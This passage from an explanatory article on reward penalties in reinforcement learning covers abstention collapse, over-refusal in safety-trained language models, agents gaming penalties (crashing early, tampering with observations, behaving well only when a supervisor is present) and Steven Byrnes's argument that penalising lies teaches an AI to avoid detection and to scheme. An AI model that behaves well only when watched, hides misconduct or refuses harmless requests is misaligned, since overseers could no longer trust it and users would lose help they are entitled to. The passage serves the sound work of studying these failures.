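The same loophole may explain a result in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Before training, the model Qwen3-4B abstained on 3% of a set of mathematics problems. After training, it abstained on 98.8% with a Brier reward and 99.9% with a logarithmic one, but only 0.6% with a variant called Log-1.

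A model can also stop answering questions that it could have learned to answer. *KARL* (2026) studied training in which the model makes several attempts at each question and learns from the differences in reward. Early on, many questions produced only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always earned more reward. Once every attempt at a question was an abstention, the rewards were equal and the model had no differences to learn from. The remedy in this case is to delay the pressure to abstain until the model has had a chance to find correct answers.

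Bottman and Oblomkov tested a gradual approach of this kind on logic problems. When a statement did not follow from the given facts, the model could try to prove that it didn't, which earned a reward only if the proof was valid. It could also claim without proof that the statement did follow, which always earned a reward. When the model trained with both rewards from the start, the share of honest answers fell to 4–15% before partly recovering. When an initial phase rewarded only valid proofs, the share stayed at 67% or above after the second reward was added.

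Adjusting the reward for abstaining may not give a developer much control over how often a model abstains. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and tried five rewards for abstaining. At −1, the models answered almost everything. At −0.9, the share of questions answered fell abruptly, even though a model should abstain at that setting only if its chance of being right is below 5%. Raising the reward further had little consistent effect. As with pattern removal in SafeLife, the tests found no usable range of middle settings.

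### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Over-refusal is a form of region avoidance in which a language model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones. Developers often teach refusal with examples instead of penalties, but refusal spreads to similar prompts in much the same way as avoidance learned from penalties. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) found that safety training made models refuse more than 20% of prompts that only looked toxic. The models' internal representations of these prompts resembled those of toxic ones, so training the models to refuse toxic prompts also made them more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

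A developer can map the avoided region by testing the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *UpSafe°C* (2025) ran such tests before and after ordinary safety training, and also with its own method.

| Response to harmless prompts that look harmful | Before | After ordinary safety training | With UpSafe°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | 26.2% | 39.9% | 30.1% |
| Partial refusal | 2.2% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
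| Full answer | 71.6% | 59.1% | 60.2% |

The corrected model refused outright much less often than the model with ordinary safety training, mostly because it gave partial refusals instead, which may still help the user. It gave full answers only slightly more often.

A direct remedy is to train on harmless prompts that share features with harmful ones. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), words such as "inject" and "drop" can trigger refusals even though both are ordinary terms in database programming. Training on harmless prompts that contain such trigger words reduced needless refusals and still made the models safer against harmful requests. Training on general harmless prompts worked much less well and sharply increased one model's refusals.

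The tiny network that learned about floors shows why the examples have to match. Its weights of −5 for both "wet" and "shiny" made it undervalue dry, shiny floors. Practice on dry, dull floors would change neither weight. Practice on dry, shiny floors alone would correct the "shiny" weight but also weaken the aversion to wet, shiny floors. Training on both kinds of shiny floor moves the weights to −10 for "wet" and 0 for "shiny", which is right for both. A designer who corrects region avoidance should therefore keep the dangerous examples in training and measure the harm again afterwards.

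### Freezing and overgeneralised fear

An idle agent resembles a rat that freezes at a warning when it could run to safety. The rat may already know how to avoid the shock. Similarly, when Che and colleagues forced their model to respond, its answers showed that it still had an ability it had stopped using.

The causes differ, however. A rat can freeze before it has learned anything about the task, whereas the Minitaur learned to stand still because its reward penalised the power used for walking, whether or not there was any danger. Reducing that penalty in simulation is a sensible remedy for the robot, but it would not remove a built-in reaction like the rat's.

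People's fear can spread from one thing to another, as it did among the grouped symbols, and a language model's refusals can spread in a similar way. But those people had learned the groups beforehand, whereas a model may group a harmless database command with an attack because they share a word. Its developer can correct this by presenting as many harmless examples as necessary, including ones the model would refuse to answer. An animal that avoids a harmless place gets no such practice unless someone prevents it from leaving, as researchers did by putting a barrier across the shuttle box.

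## Checking whether the agent evades the penalty without avoiding the harm

An agent that does nothing at least avoids the harm, but an agent can also game the penalty by learning to reduce it while the harm continues. DeepMind (2020) uses the broader term "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets an objective as written but not as its designer intended. It had collected about 60 examples by then.

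Agents may game penalties by ending the episode before more penalties accumulate, accepting a penalty smaller than the gain, undoing whatever the penalty measures, or behaving well only where somebody measures the harm.

### Ending the episode to stop the penalties

Suppose a robot loses 1 point at every step, to encourage it to hurry, and earns 10 for reaching a goal 40 steps away. A crash brings a penalty of 5 and ends the episode. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns 10 − 40 = −30. Crashing after three steps returns −3 − 5 = −8, so the robot gets a higher return by crashing.

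The table compares some possible remedies. The last column is for a robot that wanders about until the episode ends at step 100.

| Change to the reward | Reach the goal | Crash after 3 steps | Wander |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | −8 | −100 |
| Crash penalty of 30 | −30 | −33 | −100 |
| Crash penalty of 100 | −30 | −103 | −100 |
| Goal reward of 40 | 0 | −8 | −100 |
| Step penalty of 0.25 | 0 | −5.75 | −25 |
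| Bonus of 1.5 per step | 30 | −3.5 | 50 |

With a crash penalty of 30, reaching the goal is the best option for a robot that can already do it, but a beginner that can only wander still does better by crashing until the penalty exceeds 97. A bonus for every step also makes crashing the worst option, but the robot then earns the most by never reaching the goal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to end episodes early termination bias, and the tendency to prolong them survival bias.

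*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found termination bias in a simulated pendulum-balancing task where the episode ended if the pendulum tipped too far. When the learner received only penalties, training could settle on tipping the pendulum over, because ending the episode stopped the penalties. Adding a penalty for ending the episode or a bonus for each step reduced the problem. The paper suggests using rewards between 0 and 1 instead of penalties, because the designer then has no bonus to tune, although learning can be slower.

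The same bias can arise when the rewards are learned instead of set by a designer. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network compares the agent's behaviour with an expert's and rewards the agent for resembling the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) examines a version in which these rewards can be positive or negative. Early in training, the network can easily distinguish the agent from the expert, so the rewards tend to be negative, and agents commonly end the episode early instead of learning to imitate. The 2020 paper, however, reports that agents can overcome both biases when rewards can be positive or negative. According to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), heavy penalties are a particular risk when an episode can end in several ways, because the agent may take the shortest path to any ending.

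### What designers of walking robots changed

Walking robots are prone to termination bias because their designers penalise many things at every time step, such as using high torque, moving jerkily and letting the feet slip. Early in training, a robot does all of these, so its penalties can outweigh its reward for walking. Falling over stops the penalties by ending the episode.

Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, dealt with this by multiplying instead of adding:

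reward = task reward × e^(0.2 × penalties)

Here "penalties" is the negative total for the step. If the task reward is 4 and the penalties total −5, adding them gives −1, so the robot gains by falling and ending the episode. Multiplying gives 4 × e⁻¹, or about 1.5, which the robot would lose if it fell. Ji and colleagues also ended the episode and gave the robot −10 whenever its body hit the ground. *Walk These Ways* (Margolis and Agrawal, 2022) uses the same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.2, out of concern that large penalties might make the robot abandon its task or end episodes early.

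However, the formula weakens large penalties. In the example, raising the total penalty from 5 to 10 lowers the reward by 0.93, but raising it from 20 to 25 lowers it by only 0.05. A robot that moves very badly therefore gains little by moving slightly better.

If all rewards are positive, ending the episode early is a deterrent because the agent loses the rewards it could still have earned. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy example movements, ended the episode when a character fell and gave it no reward for the remaining time.

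Penalties can also undermine a method called Constraints as Terminations, which enforces limits on quantities such as joint speed. When the robot breaks a limit, the method multiplies its present and future rewards by 1 − δ, where δ increases with the size of the violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a violent movement earns a task reward of 4 and a penalty of 6 for using too much power. The total is −2 if δ is 0, −1 if δ is 0.5, and 0 if δ is 1, so the robot loses less on that step by breaking the limit more severely.

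To address this, the paper replaces each penalty with a positive reward for the opposite behaviour, such as using little power. If the violent movement earns 4 for the task and 0.2 for efficiency, its total falls from 4.2 to 2.1 and then to 0 as δ rises. The paper derives the problem from the formula rather than from observing a robot that learned to exploit it.

### Accepting the penalty

An agent sometimes accepts a penalty because the gain is larger. The skilled delivery robot does this when it takes the short route at a penalty of 80, and the agent with intrinsic fear may have done the same in Seaquest.

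*Trial without Error* (2017) describes a clearer case in the video game Road Runner. Agents have learned to lose a life on purpose at a precise moment so that they repeat part of Level 1, where they earn more points than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. The researchers classed any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe and used a trained network, the Blocker, to stop actions that would lead to one. They warn that the agent, exploring at random, may find deaths that the Blocker does not recognise because they look different from its training examples, and may then learn to repeat them. A designer should therefore test such a detector on the trained agent's behaviour as well as on examples collected beforehand.

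Constraints as Terminations also allows such trades if the designer caps δ below 1. With a cap of 0.1, the worst violation takes away only a tenth of the robot's remaining reward. A robot with 50 still to earn loses at most 5, so it gains from any violation that brings in more. The lunar paper therefore describes these soft limits as strong preferences that a trained robot will probably still break occasionally. For events that must never happen, such as a fall, the designer can set δ to 1.

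### Undoing what the penalty measures

To discourage side effects, a designer may penalise any difference from how things would have been if the agent had done nothing. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) warn in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that an agent may then complete its task and afterwards restore the situation that inaction would have produced. For example, if the delivery robot had done nothing, the parcel would still be at the depot, so after collecting its reward for the delivery, the robot could reduce its penalty by taking the parcel back. A penalty for differences from the starting state creates the same incentive.

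An agent can also undo the side effect that the penalty measures without repairing the harm. If the penalty depends only on whether the furniture is in its original place, a robot might push a cabinet through a glass door and then put the cabinet back.

Both examples are hypothetical, and Leike and colleagues give a warning rather than an experimental result. In the closest observed case, SafeLife agents reduced their penalty by destroying new growth.

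Turner and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the incentive to take the parcel back, because doing nothing after the delivery leaves the parcel with the customer. However, the robot in the other example could still break the glass door if the penalty didn't take doors into account.

### Behaving well only where somebody measures the harm

Leike and colleagues also tested a penalty that applied only some of the time. In a small grid world, an agent earned 50 for reaching a goal and lost 1 per step. The short path crossed a tile with a penalty of 30, but the penalty applied only when a supervisor was present. The supervisor was present in half of the episodes, and the agent could see which. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracted the 30 whenever the agent crossed the tile, whether or not the supervisor was present.

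Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. Both earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden score. They compare this to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

In another of their grid worlds, the agent could alter its own observations. It earned a reward for each tomato plant that looked watered, and each plant had a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent could keep watering the plants or step into a bucket that made them all look watered. Both algorithms learned to use the bucket. Because the episodes had a fixed length, the result would be the same with a penalty for every plant that looked dry.

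Harm can also fall outside the period that the reward covers. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, a robot that earned its end-of-episode reward over too short a period learned to jump or lean towards the target at the last moment. The simulated episode ended before the robot could crash, but a real robot would have crashed. The designers made the reward cover the last full second of a six-second episode, so the robot had to stop at the target and stay upright.

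A partial record can be misleading. Suppose the delivery robot receives a penalty only for accidents recorded by a camera that runs on half of its trips.

| Camera | Penalty | Route | Recorded accidents per 1,000 trips | Actual accidents per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | 100 | Long | 10 | 10 |
| On half the time, and the robot can tell | 100 | Long if on, short if off | 5 | 30 |
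| On half the time, and the robot cannot tell | 100 | Short | 25 | 50 |
| On half the time, and the robot cannot tell | 200 | Long | 5 | 10 |

Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections, so that the agent always has a reason to behave as if watched. But at a penalty of 100, hiding the camera's state makes things worse, because the average penalty per accident is then only 50, too small to keep the robot off the short route. The designer has to double the penalty to make up for the accidents the camera misses. The recorded accident figure is 5 both for the robot that behaves well only on camera and for the one that always takes the long route, although the first has three times as many accidents.

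### The argument about getting caught

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that penalties for lying will fail in a similar way. He is mainly concerned with brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI with learning algorithms similar to the human brain's. He bases this claim on reasoning rather than experiments.

Overseers can penalise only the lies they notice, so a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for being caught lying. Byrnes thinks training will favour learning to avoid being caught, because being caught predicts the penalties better than lying does.

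Suppose an AI receives a reward of +2 for a lie that overseers miss and −10 for one they notice, and that they notice 80% of its lies. If the AI treats all lies alike, it learns a value of −7.6 for lying and stops. But every noticed lie turns out 2.4 worse than this estimate, and every unnoticed one 9.6 better. An AI that can tell the two kinds apart avoids these errors by learning a value of −10 for lies that overseers will notice and +2 for the rest.

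Byrnes argues that sampling asymmetry does not prevent this. An AI that gave up lying early would never find out that some lies go unpunished, but Byrnes says an AI cannot learn a rule without sometimes breaking it, and there is no sharp line between honesty and dishonesty. Leaving out a detail barely worth mentioning shades into concealment, and flattery shades into manipulation, so the AI keeps finding small violations that go unpunished. Byrnes expects it to end up scheming, which means appearing cooperative while looking for a chance to do something much worse.

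One objection is that developers base rewards on what an AI did over a limited period, so training would not reinforce a scheme that takes longer to succeed. Byrnes answers that an AI capable of foresight can make plans that extend far beyond its training, as people do. He gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan. He makes this claim about brain-like AGI and is less definite about language models.

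Another objection is that imperfect overseers are enough if the AI cannot systematically exploit them. Byrnes accepts that capable AI assistants might keep an AI from drifting very far. But he is asking whether the AI would misbehave if it were sure of success, and he thinks a few missed violations are enough to teach it to want to misbehave. The two sides are partly discussing different things, because good oversight can prevent harm whatever the AI wants.

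Training might also favour "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Byrnes replies that simplicity matters only when the evidence doesn't favour either rule, and that reinforcement learning already produces rules with exceptions. A program can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. The grid world with the supervisor supports him, since both algorithms learned the exception. But their observations showed whether the supervisor was there, and judging whether a person will notice a lie may be much harder for an AI.

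Critics also point out that rewards that depend on an AI's internal states could have the same problem, because the AI might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agrees. He says his argument applies to at least some such rewards, and that he has not fully worked out where it stops applying.

The early steps of the argument are the best supported, because simple agents learn to behave differently when a penalty does not apply. The step from small, unpunished violations to large-scale scheming is much less certain and concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. Researchers have found that penalising an existing language model's visible reasoning can hide misconduct instead of removing it.

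### Three checks

The designer should measure harm independently of the penalty, as the hidden score does in the grid worlds. For the delivery robot, someone could inspect a random sample of trips. In 400 trips, an inspector would find about 12 accidents if the robot behaved well only on camera, and about 4 if it always took the long route. The designer should keep these results out of the reward, because the agent could otherwise learn to game them too. Retraining the agent repeatedly until it passes the inspection carries a similar risk.

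The designer can also compare the return of an evasive trajectory with that of an honest one, preferably before training, by listing every way an episode can end and calculating the return for reaching each ending as early as possible. The designer needs to calculate the honest return for an unskilled agent as well as a skilled one, since a crash penalty of 30 deterred only a robot that could reach the goal. If the evasive trajectory has the higher return, the designer has to change the reward, because further training will only make the agent better at evading. If the honest trajectory has the higher return and the agent still evades, the problem lies in the training.

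Finally, the designer should test the agent where the penalty is absent. The test should remove the signs that the penalty applies, such as the camera or the supervisor, and count accidents by other means. Setting the penalty to zero is not enough, because an agent that has finished learning responds to those signs rather than to the penalty itself. The robot that can tell whether the camera is on would have about 3 accidents in 300 trips with it on and about 15 in 300 trips with it off. The designer should also let some episodes run past their usual end, which would reveal a robot that lunges at its target just before that point.

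Passing these tests does not prove that an agent is safe. Byrnes recommends staging opportunities to misbehave as a check, but doubts that penalising an AI for taking them would remove its desire to misbehave. He compares such an AI to a prisoner whom guards have repeatedly caught and punished for trying to escape. If a riot leaves the front door open and unguarded, the prisoner will probably still leave.

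## Giving the agent a separate system for learning fear

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns one value for each action, which combines all the rewards and penalties it expects. If a shortcut does 5 points of damage to a robot and leads to a delivery worth 10, the shortcut's value settles near 5, the same as a harmless route worth 5, so the agent can't tell from the values which route does damage. This is reasonable as long as the robot survives to collect its rewards, but damage can add up until the robot breaks down, and no later gain makes up for that.

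Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, argue that an agent exploring an unfamiliar place may do better with a separate memory for harm that reward cannot cancel. Animals seem to have one. Kamin's rats pressed a lever for food less often when they heard the shuttle-box warning, although pressing that lever had never led to a shock.

An earlier algorithm, MaxPain, tested the same idea. In *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, Elfwing and Seymour (2017) asked whether the brain's separate punishment system has a computational advantage or exists only because neurons have trouble representing negative quantities. In MaxPain, one learner predicts best-case reward and another predicts worst-case punishment, and the agent combines the two to choose an action.

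A worst-case learner spreads fear further than a DQN does. In the staircase example, a penalty of 10 did not lower the DQN's value for approaching the stairs if the robot could still turn round at the top. A worst-case learner's predictions are based on the robot rolling forward, so it predicts harm all the way back along the approach. The robot then stays further from the edge, but it may also avoid a landing it could cross safely.

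A neural-network version followed in 2018. Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, replaced the strict best and worst cases with smoother versions and gave each learner its own replay buffer. The punishment learner produces a policy that seeks pain, which the agent reverses when it acts. The method sorts each experience by comparing how likely the two policies are to choose the action. If the pain-seeking policy would choose it with a probability of 0.6 and the goal-reaching policy with 0.2, the ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so the experience probably goes to the punishment buffer. The method steered a simulated Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot, through mazes better than competing methods did. Separate buffers should also reduce forgetting, for the same reason as the danger buffer in intrinsic fear.

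### Two learners and a weight

Mahajan and colleagues' model has an instrumental learner and a fear learner. The instrumental learner uses ordinary Q-learning, the method behind the DQN, but with a table in place of a network. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action from the full reward R, penalties included. The fear learner receives only the harmful part of the reward:

p = −min(R, 0)

A reward of +1 therefore gives p = 0, and a penalty of 0.1 gives p = 0.1. From this signal, the fear learner estimates how much harm will follow from each state:

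V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α[p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

Positive rewards do not appear in this equation, so they cannot reduce the fear. Painless visits do erase the memory, as they would in any critic, although Mahajan and colleagues call it "un-erasable".

To choose an action, the agent gives each one a score:

- for a withdrawal action: (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV_p(s)
- for any other action: (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

The weight ω (omega), between 0 and 1, sets how much fear influences the choice. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Fear here pushes the agent directly towards withdrawal, as it makes animals freeze or flee. In two-factor theory, fear instead affects behaviour by teaching the animal which action brings relief.

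Suppose the agent can go forward, with a Q of 0.6, or step back, with a Q of 0.3, and the fear value of its current state is 0.5. With ω at 0.5, going forward scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and stepping back scores 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent will probably step back. The table gives the results for other weights, using a softmax temperature of 0.1, the value Mahajan and colleagues' agents reached after 360 episodes.

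| ω | Score for going forward | Score for stepping back | Chance of going forward | The same chance if the fear value were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 90% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 27% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 1% | 57% |

Raising ω in the formula adds fear but also shrinks the instrumental values. As the last column shows, an agent with a high ω therefore chooses almost at random in places where it has nothing to fear.

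Reward cannot cancel the fear memory, but it can outweigh fear in a given choice. With ω at 0.5, the agent in the example prefers to go forward once the Q-value of doing so exceeds 0.8. A reviewer of Mahajan and colleagues' paper objected that the model is not strictly safe, because a large enough expected reward will lead the agent to its death. The reviewer suggested ruling out any option whose expected harm exceeds a fixed threshold.

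The agent also needs a way to identify which actions count as withdrawal. Mahajan and colleagues identified them by first training the agent in the same maze, from random starting points and with penalties only. Another reviewer pointed out that such an agent would meet a vast amount of danger before its safe exploration began. Mahajan and colleagues reply that an animal would already have its withdrawal actions from evolution. A robot's designer would have to train the robot in a simulator or write the withdrawal actions by hand.

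### Fear that follows surprise

A fixed ω makes the agent as fearful after a thousand episodes as it was at the start. Mahajan and colleagues therefore also tested a flexible ω that depends on how surprising recent events have been. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its prediction errors δ, ignoring their sign:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α)Ω + α_Ω α|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Psychologists call this average, Ω, Pearce–Hall associability. The setting α_Ω controls how fast it changes, and κ converts it into the weight ω. In the main experiment α was 0.1, α_Ω was 0.6 and κ was 6.5, so each new error contributed 6% of its size to the average. If every error had a size of 0.1, Ω would settle at 0.1 and ω at 0.65. If the errors then shrank to 0.02, ω would fall to 0.13.

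Good surprises also raise ω. If ω starts at zero, an unexpected penalty of 0.1 raises it to only 0.04, while an unexpected reward of 1 raises it to 0.39. A robot that had just found something valuable would therefore become more cautious near any danger it already knew about.

The average also combines errors from ignorance with errors from chance, which Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge. With a penalty of 100 and accurate estimates for both routes, the skilled delivery robot still has an average error of 10.5 on the short route and 2.1 on the long one, because accidents happen at random. Fear would stay five times as strong on the short route, which is useful here. But a route with no accidents that gave a reward of 0 or 20 at random would produce an average error of 10, almost as much as the short route.

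The usual advice is to start penalties small and raise them as the agent improves, but here fear starts high and fades. Early in training, high fear might keep the robot at the depot, as a penalty of 100 does. Nothing surprising happens there, however, so Ω shrinks by 6% with each update and ω halves in about 11 updates. The robot should then start trying the routes again, much as it does when the multiplier on a constraint falls.

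### Results in simulated mazes

In the main test, the agent crossed a grid from one corner to a goal worth 1 in the opposite corner, and each painful cell gave a penalty of 0.1. One move in ten went sideways by chance. Mahajan and colleagues ran each agent ten times for 1,000 episodes and recorded its total pain and total steps.

| Agent | Pain during learning | Steps during learning |
|---|---|---|
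| ω = 0.1 | More than with ω = 0.5 | Fewer than with ω = 0.5 |
| ω = 0.5 | The least of the three fixed weights | More than with flexible ω |
| ω = 0.9 | More than with ω = 0.5 | Far too many, because it lost sight of the goal |
| Flexible ω | Almost as little as with ω = 0.5 | Far fewer than with ω = 0.5 |

Moderate fear made the agent safer but slower, and extreme fear made it worse in both respects. An episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, so a wandering agent kept moving and could slip into a painful cell. In another maze, where three routes differed in how painful they were, more fear made the agent safer up to ω = 0.7, but beyond that it increased the pain.

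The flexible weight settled at 0.42 instead of 0 because the random slips kept producing errors. When the goal moved to a different corner halfway through training, the agent with the flexible weight found it efficiently, while the one with ω fixed at 0.5 kept its old behavior.

Mahajan and colleagues searched for the best κ and α_Ω in each maze. They claim only that some settings improve the compromise between safety and speed. Each maze also had its own best fixed ω, so the designer has to tune settings with either a fixed ω or the flexible rule.

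Fear can also stop an agent from acting. In another maze, Mahajan and colleagues let the agent stay still, though doing so was painful. Agents with constant fear often failed to reach the goal within the limit of 100 steps and remained in pain, while the agent with flexible fear overcame this problem. Mahajan and colleagues compare the stuck agents to the quarter of rats that fail an avoidance task because they freeze.

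The T-maze experiment shows most clearly how fear can override a larger reward. The left arm led to a reward of 0.1, and the right arm led to a reward of 1 through a painful patch that took away at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm was only slightly better, and an agent without fear chose each arm about half the time. As ω increased, the agent increasingly avoided the right arm, and less of the larger reward's value spread back along the path to it. This is sampling asymmetry, since the agent visited that path too rarely to learn what was at its end.

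Mahajan and colleagues present this result as a soft upper bound on losses, but they tested only fixed weights in the T-maze. Under the flexible rule, fear fades as the pain becomes predictable, so the agent might start accepting the pain again. One agent therefore limited its losses and a different one made the best compromise, and it is unclear whether a single agent could do both.

### The jellyfish experiment

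Mahajan and colleagues then looked for flexible fear in people. Twenty-eight healthy volunteers wore virtual-reality headsets and saw a series of coloured jellyfish. They had about two seconds to touch each one or pull their hand back, and then sometimes received a painful electric shock.

The jellyfish came in four colours, with 60 trials each. For one colour, touching the jellyfish led to a shock 20% of the time and withdrawing led to one 80% of the time. For another, these chances were reversed. For the first 120 trials, the other two colours carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the person did. After that, touching became the safer choice for one of them and withdrawing for the other, with the same 20% and 80% chances. If people have flexible fear, they should withdraw too readily at first, and less so once they can control the outcome.

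The volunteers received an average of 89 shocks in 240 trials. Random choices would have led to 120, and perfect choices from the first trial to 66, so the volunteers learned the task reasonably well. But the direct measures of behaviour did not show the predicted effects. The bias towards withdrawing came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.0504), but its decline over the session was clearly not significant (p = 0.76). Reaction times gave no significant result either. Mahajan and colleagues point out that these measures cannot distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random one.

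The support for flexible fear comes from comparing four models of the same choices. Each model's score in the table estimates how badly it would predict choices it was not fitted to, so lower is better.

| Model | Choices only | Choices and reaction times |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental learning | 8,202 | 12,539 |
| With a general preference for touching or withdrawing | 7,960 | 12,303 |
| With fixed fear as well | 7,948 | 12,296 |
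| With flexible fear instead | 7,864 | 12,206 |

Flexible fear improved the fit much more than fixed fear did. The largest improvement came from the general preference, which for most people was a preference for touching the jellyfish and had nothing to do with learned fear.

Uncertainty only decreased in this experiment, so a model in which fear's influence faded with practice might have fitted about as well. None of the four models included this kind of fading. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test would also need jellyfish that became less predictable halfway through. If fear then grew again, surprise would explain this much better than practice would.

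Another human experiment fits the model less well. In *Costly avoidance of Pavlovian fear stimuli* (2022), people gave up rewards to avoid a cue that had been paired with an unpleasant outcome. They avoided it less as the task went on, but still avoided it strongly after 324 trials without the outcome. If fear depended mainly on recent surprises, it should have had little influence by then. People also avoided the cue less when the reward for approaching it was high, so reward can outweigh fear in people as it can in the model.

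### Whether a larger penalty would do the same

The most serious objection to the maze results came from a reviewer, who argued that plain Q-learning with larger penalties would probably do as well and noted that the paper did not include this comparison. Mahajan and colleagues concede that greater sensitivity to punishment might produce similar behaviour, and do not claim that a separate fear system is necessary.

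The T-maze illustrates the objection. Without discounting, the right arm is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the left arm is worth 0.1. If the designer doubles every penalty, the right arm is worth 0, and an ordinary agent with no second learner prefers the left. Any multiple above 1.8 has the same effect.

Mahajan and colleagues' answer is mainly biological. Brain-imaging studies have not reliably located anything that scales punishments up or down, whereas the circuits for Pavlovian fear are well known. The brain may therefore use a fear system to do what a designer does by setting a larger penalty. This supports using the model in neuroscience but gives engineers little reason to prefer it.

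Another alternative is a risk-averse objective such as conditional value at risk, which maximises the average of the worst outcomes. Suppose the delivery robot considers only the worst 5% of its trips, with a penalty of 3 for an accident. On the short route, all of those trips are accidents, so the average is −3. On the long route, one in five of them is an accident and the rest earn 6, so the average is 4.2. The robot therefore takes the long route, which it would do under the ordinary objective only once the penalty reached 89. However, if the penalty exceeded 24, the risk-averse robot would stay at the depot.

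Mahajan and colleagues describe this objective as the correct solution to the wrong problem, because it considers only the worst outcomes. They describe Pavlovian fear as the wrong solution to the correct problem, because the agent still pursues its ordinary return but fear distorts its choices. Engineers can inspect the first kind of error more easily, because the objective defines which outcomes count. Mahajan's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, includes this work and also proposes a way to combine several values optimally, to avoid the mistakes that Pavlovian fear causes.

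Some evidence from robotics does support handling reward and punishment separately. Takumi Aotani's *報酬と罰を考慮した安全な強化学習* ("Safe reinforcement learning that considers reward and punishment") describes robots learning to push an object. An ordinary actor-critic agent prioritised safety so heavily that it never learned the task. An agent with separate values for reward and punishment learned it and was equally safe. A smaller penalty might also have let the ordinary agent learn the task, though it might not have been as safe.

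### Separate pathways for good and bad outcomes

*A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) describes a more detailed model of the brain, which suggests two further features that a designer might copy. The model, called PVLV for "primary value, learned value", simulates the circuits that produce short bursts and dips in dopamine. The learned-value part, based on the amygdala, responds to cues that predict an outcome. The primary-value part, based on the ventral striatum, learns when to expect the outcome and cancels the dopamine response to it.

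Both parts have separate pathways for good and bad outcomes. Each pathway has two opposing sides, one for evidence that the outcome is coming and one for evidence that it is not. When a shock stops following a tone, the model keeps the original fear memory and builds up a second memory that counteracts it.

Suppose a tone has a fear strength of 10, and extinction has built up an opposing strength of 8. The animal shows a fear of 2, but the original 10 is still there, which fits the finding that animals relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. In the model, the opposing memory depends much more on the surroundings than the original one does, so most of the fear can return in a new place. A robot built this way could learn that a certain floor is safe in summer without losing its aversion to wet floors. But safe practice in a laboratory might do little to reduce its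 fear in a real building.

The other feature is that expecting a punishment never fully cancels the response to it. In an ordinary temporal-difference learner, a penalty that arrives exactly as predicted produces no prediction error. But monkeys' dopamine neurons continue to dip at a puff of air to the face even after long training in which a cue always predicts it. Mollick and colleagues reproduce this by limiting how much of the response an expectation can cancel. They argue that it makes sense for an animal to keep learning from harm it expects, because it should keep looking for a way to avoid it.

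Flexible fear, by contrast, can fade while harm continues. If a robot scrapes the same wall on every trip, the damage soon becomes predictable, so the prediction errors shrink and ω falls towards 0. The penalty still counts in the instrumental values, but the additional protection is gone. A designer who ties fear to surprise may therefore want to set a minimum for ω in places where harm still occurs.

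PVLV also reproduces the weak burst that dopamine neurons can fire when an expected punishment does not arrive. In the model, a cue that reliably predicts the absence of punishment comes to trigger a small burst too. This burst could help explain why Fernando's rats worked for a safety signal, but it remains only a prediction of the model, because Mollick and colleagues knew of no recordings from dopamine neurons during this kind of training. The model also includes a small group of dopamine neurons that burst at unpleasant events instead of dipping.

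These simulations all cover Pavlovian learning, in which the model never has to choose an action, so they do not show whether it would learn to avoid anything. Mollick and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the weak bursts of relief are strong enough to teach avoidance. A permanent response to expected harm might also cause problems in an agent, because it would keep discouraging an action whose benefits outweigh the damage.

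### Fear learned from examples

The fear learners in MaxPain and in Mahajan and colleagues' model have to experience harm before they can predict it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent fear from a few examples, as a parent might warn a child. They used a simulated world called Sidewalk, where an agent sees only what is in front of it and has to walk to a goal without stepping into the street. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no signal that the street is worse than any other way of failing to reach the goal.

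The training worked as follows:

1. The researchers recorded 38 short sequences in which an agent approached the street within three actions, and 38 in which it moved in other directions.
2. They trained a network with an external memory to distinguish the two kinds of sequence.
3. While a new agent learned the task with PPO, this network compared the agent's recent views with the stored examples.
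4. If the similarity to the dangerous sequences passed a threshold, the agent received a penalty that grew with the similarity.

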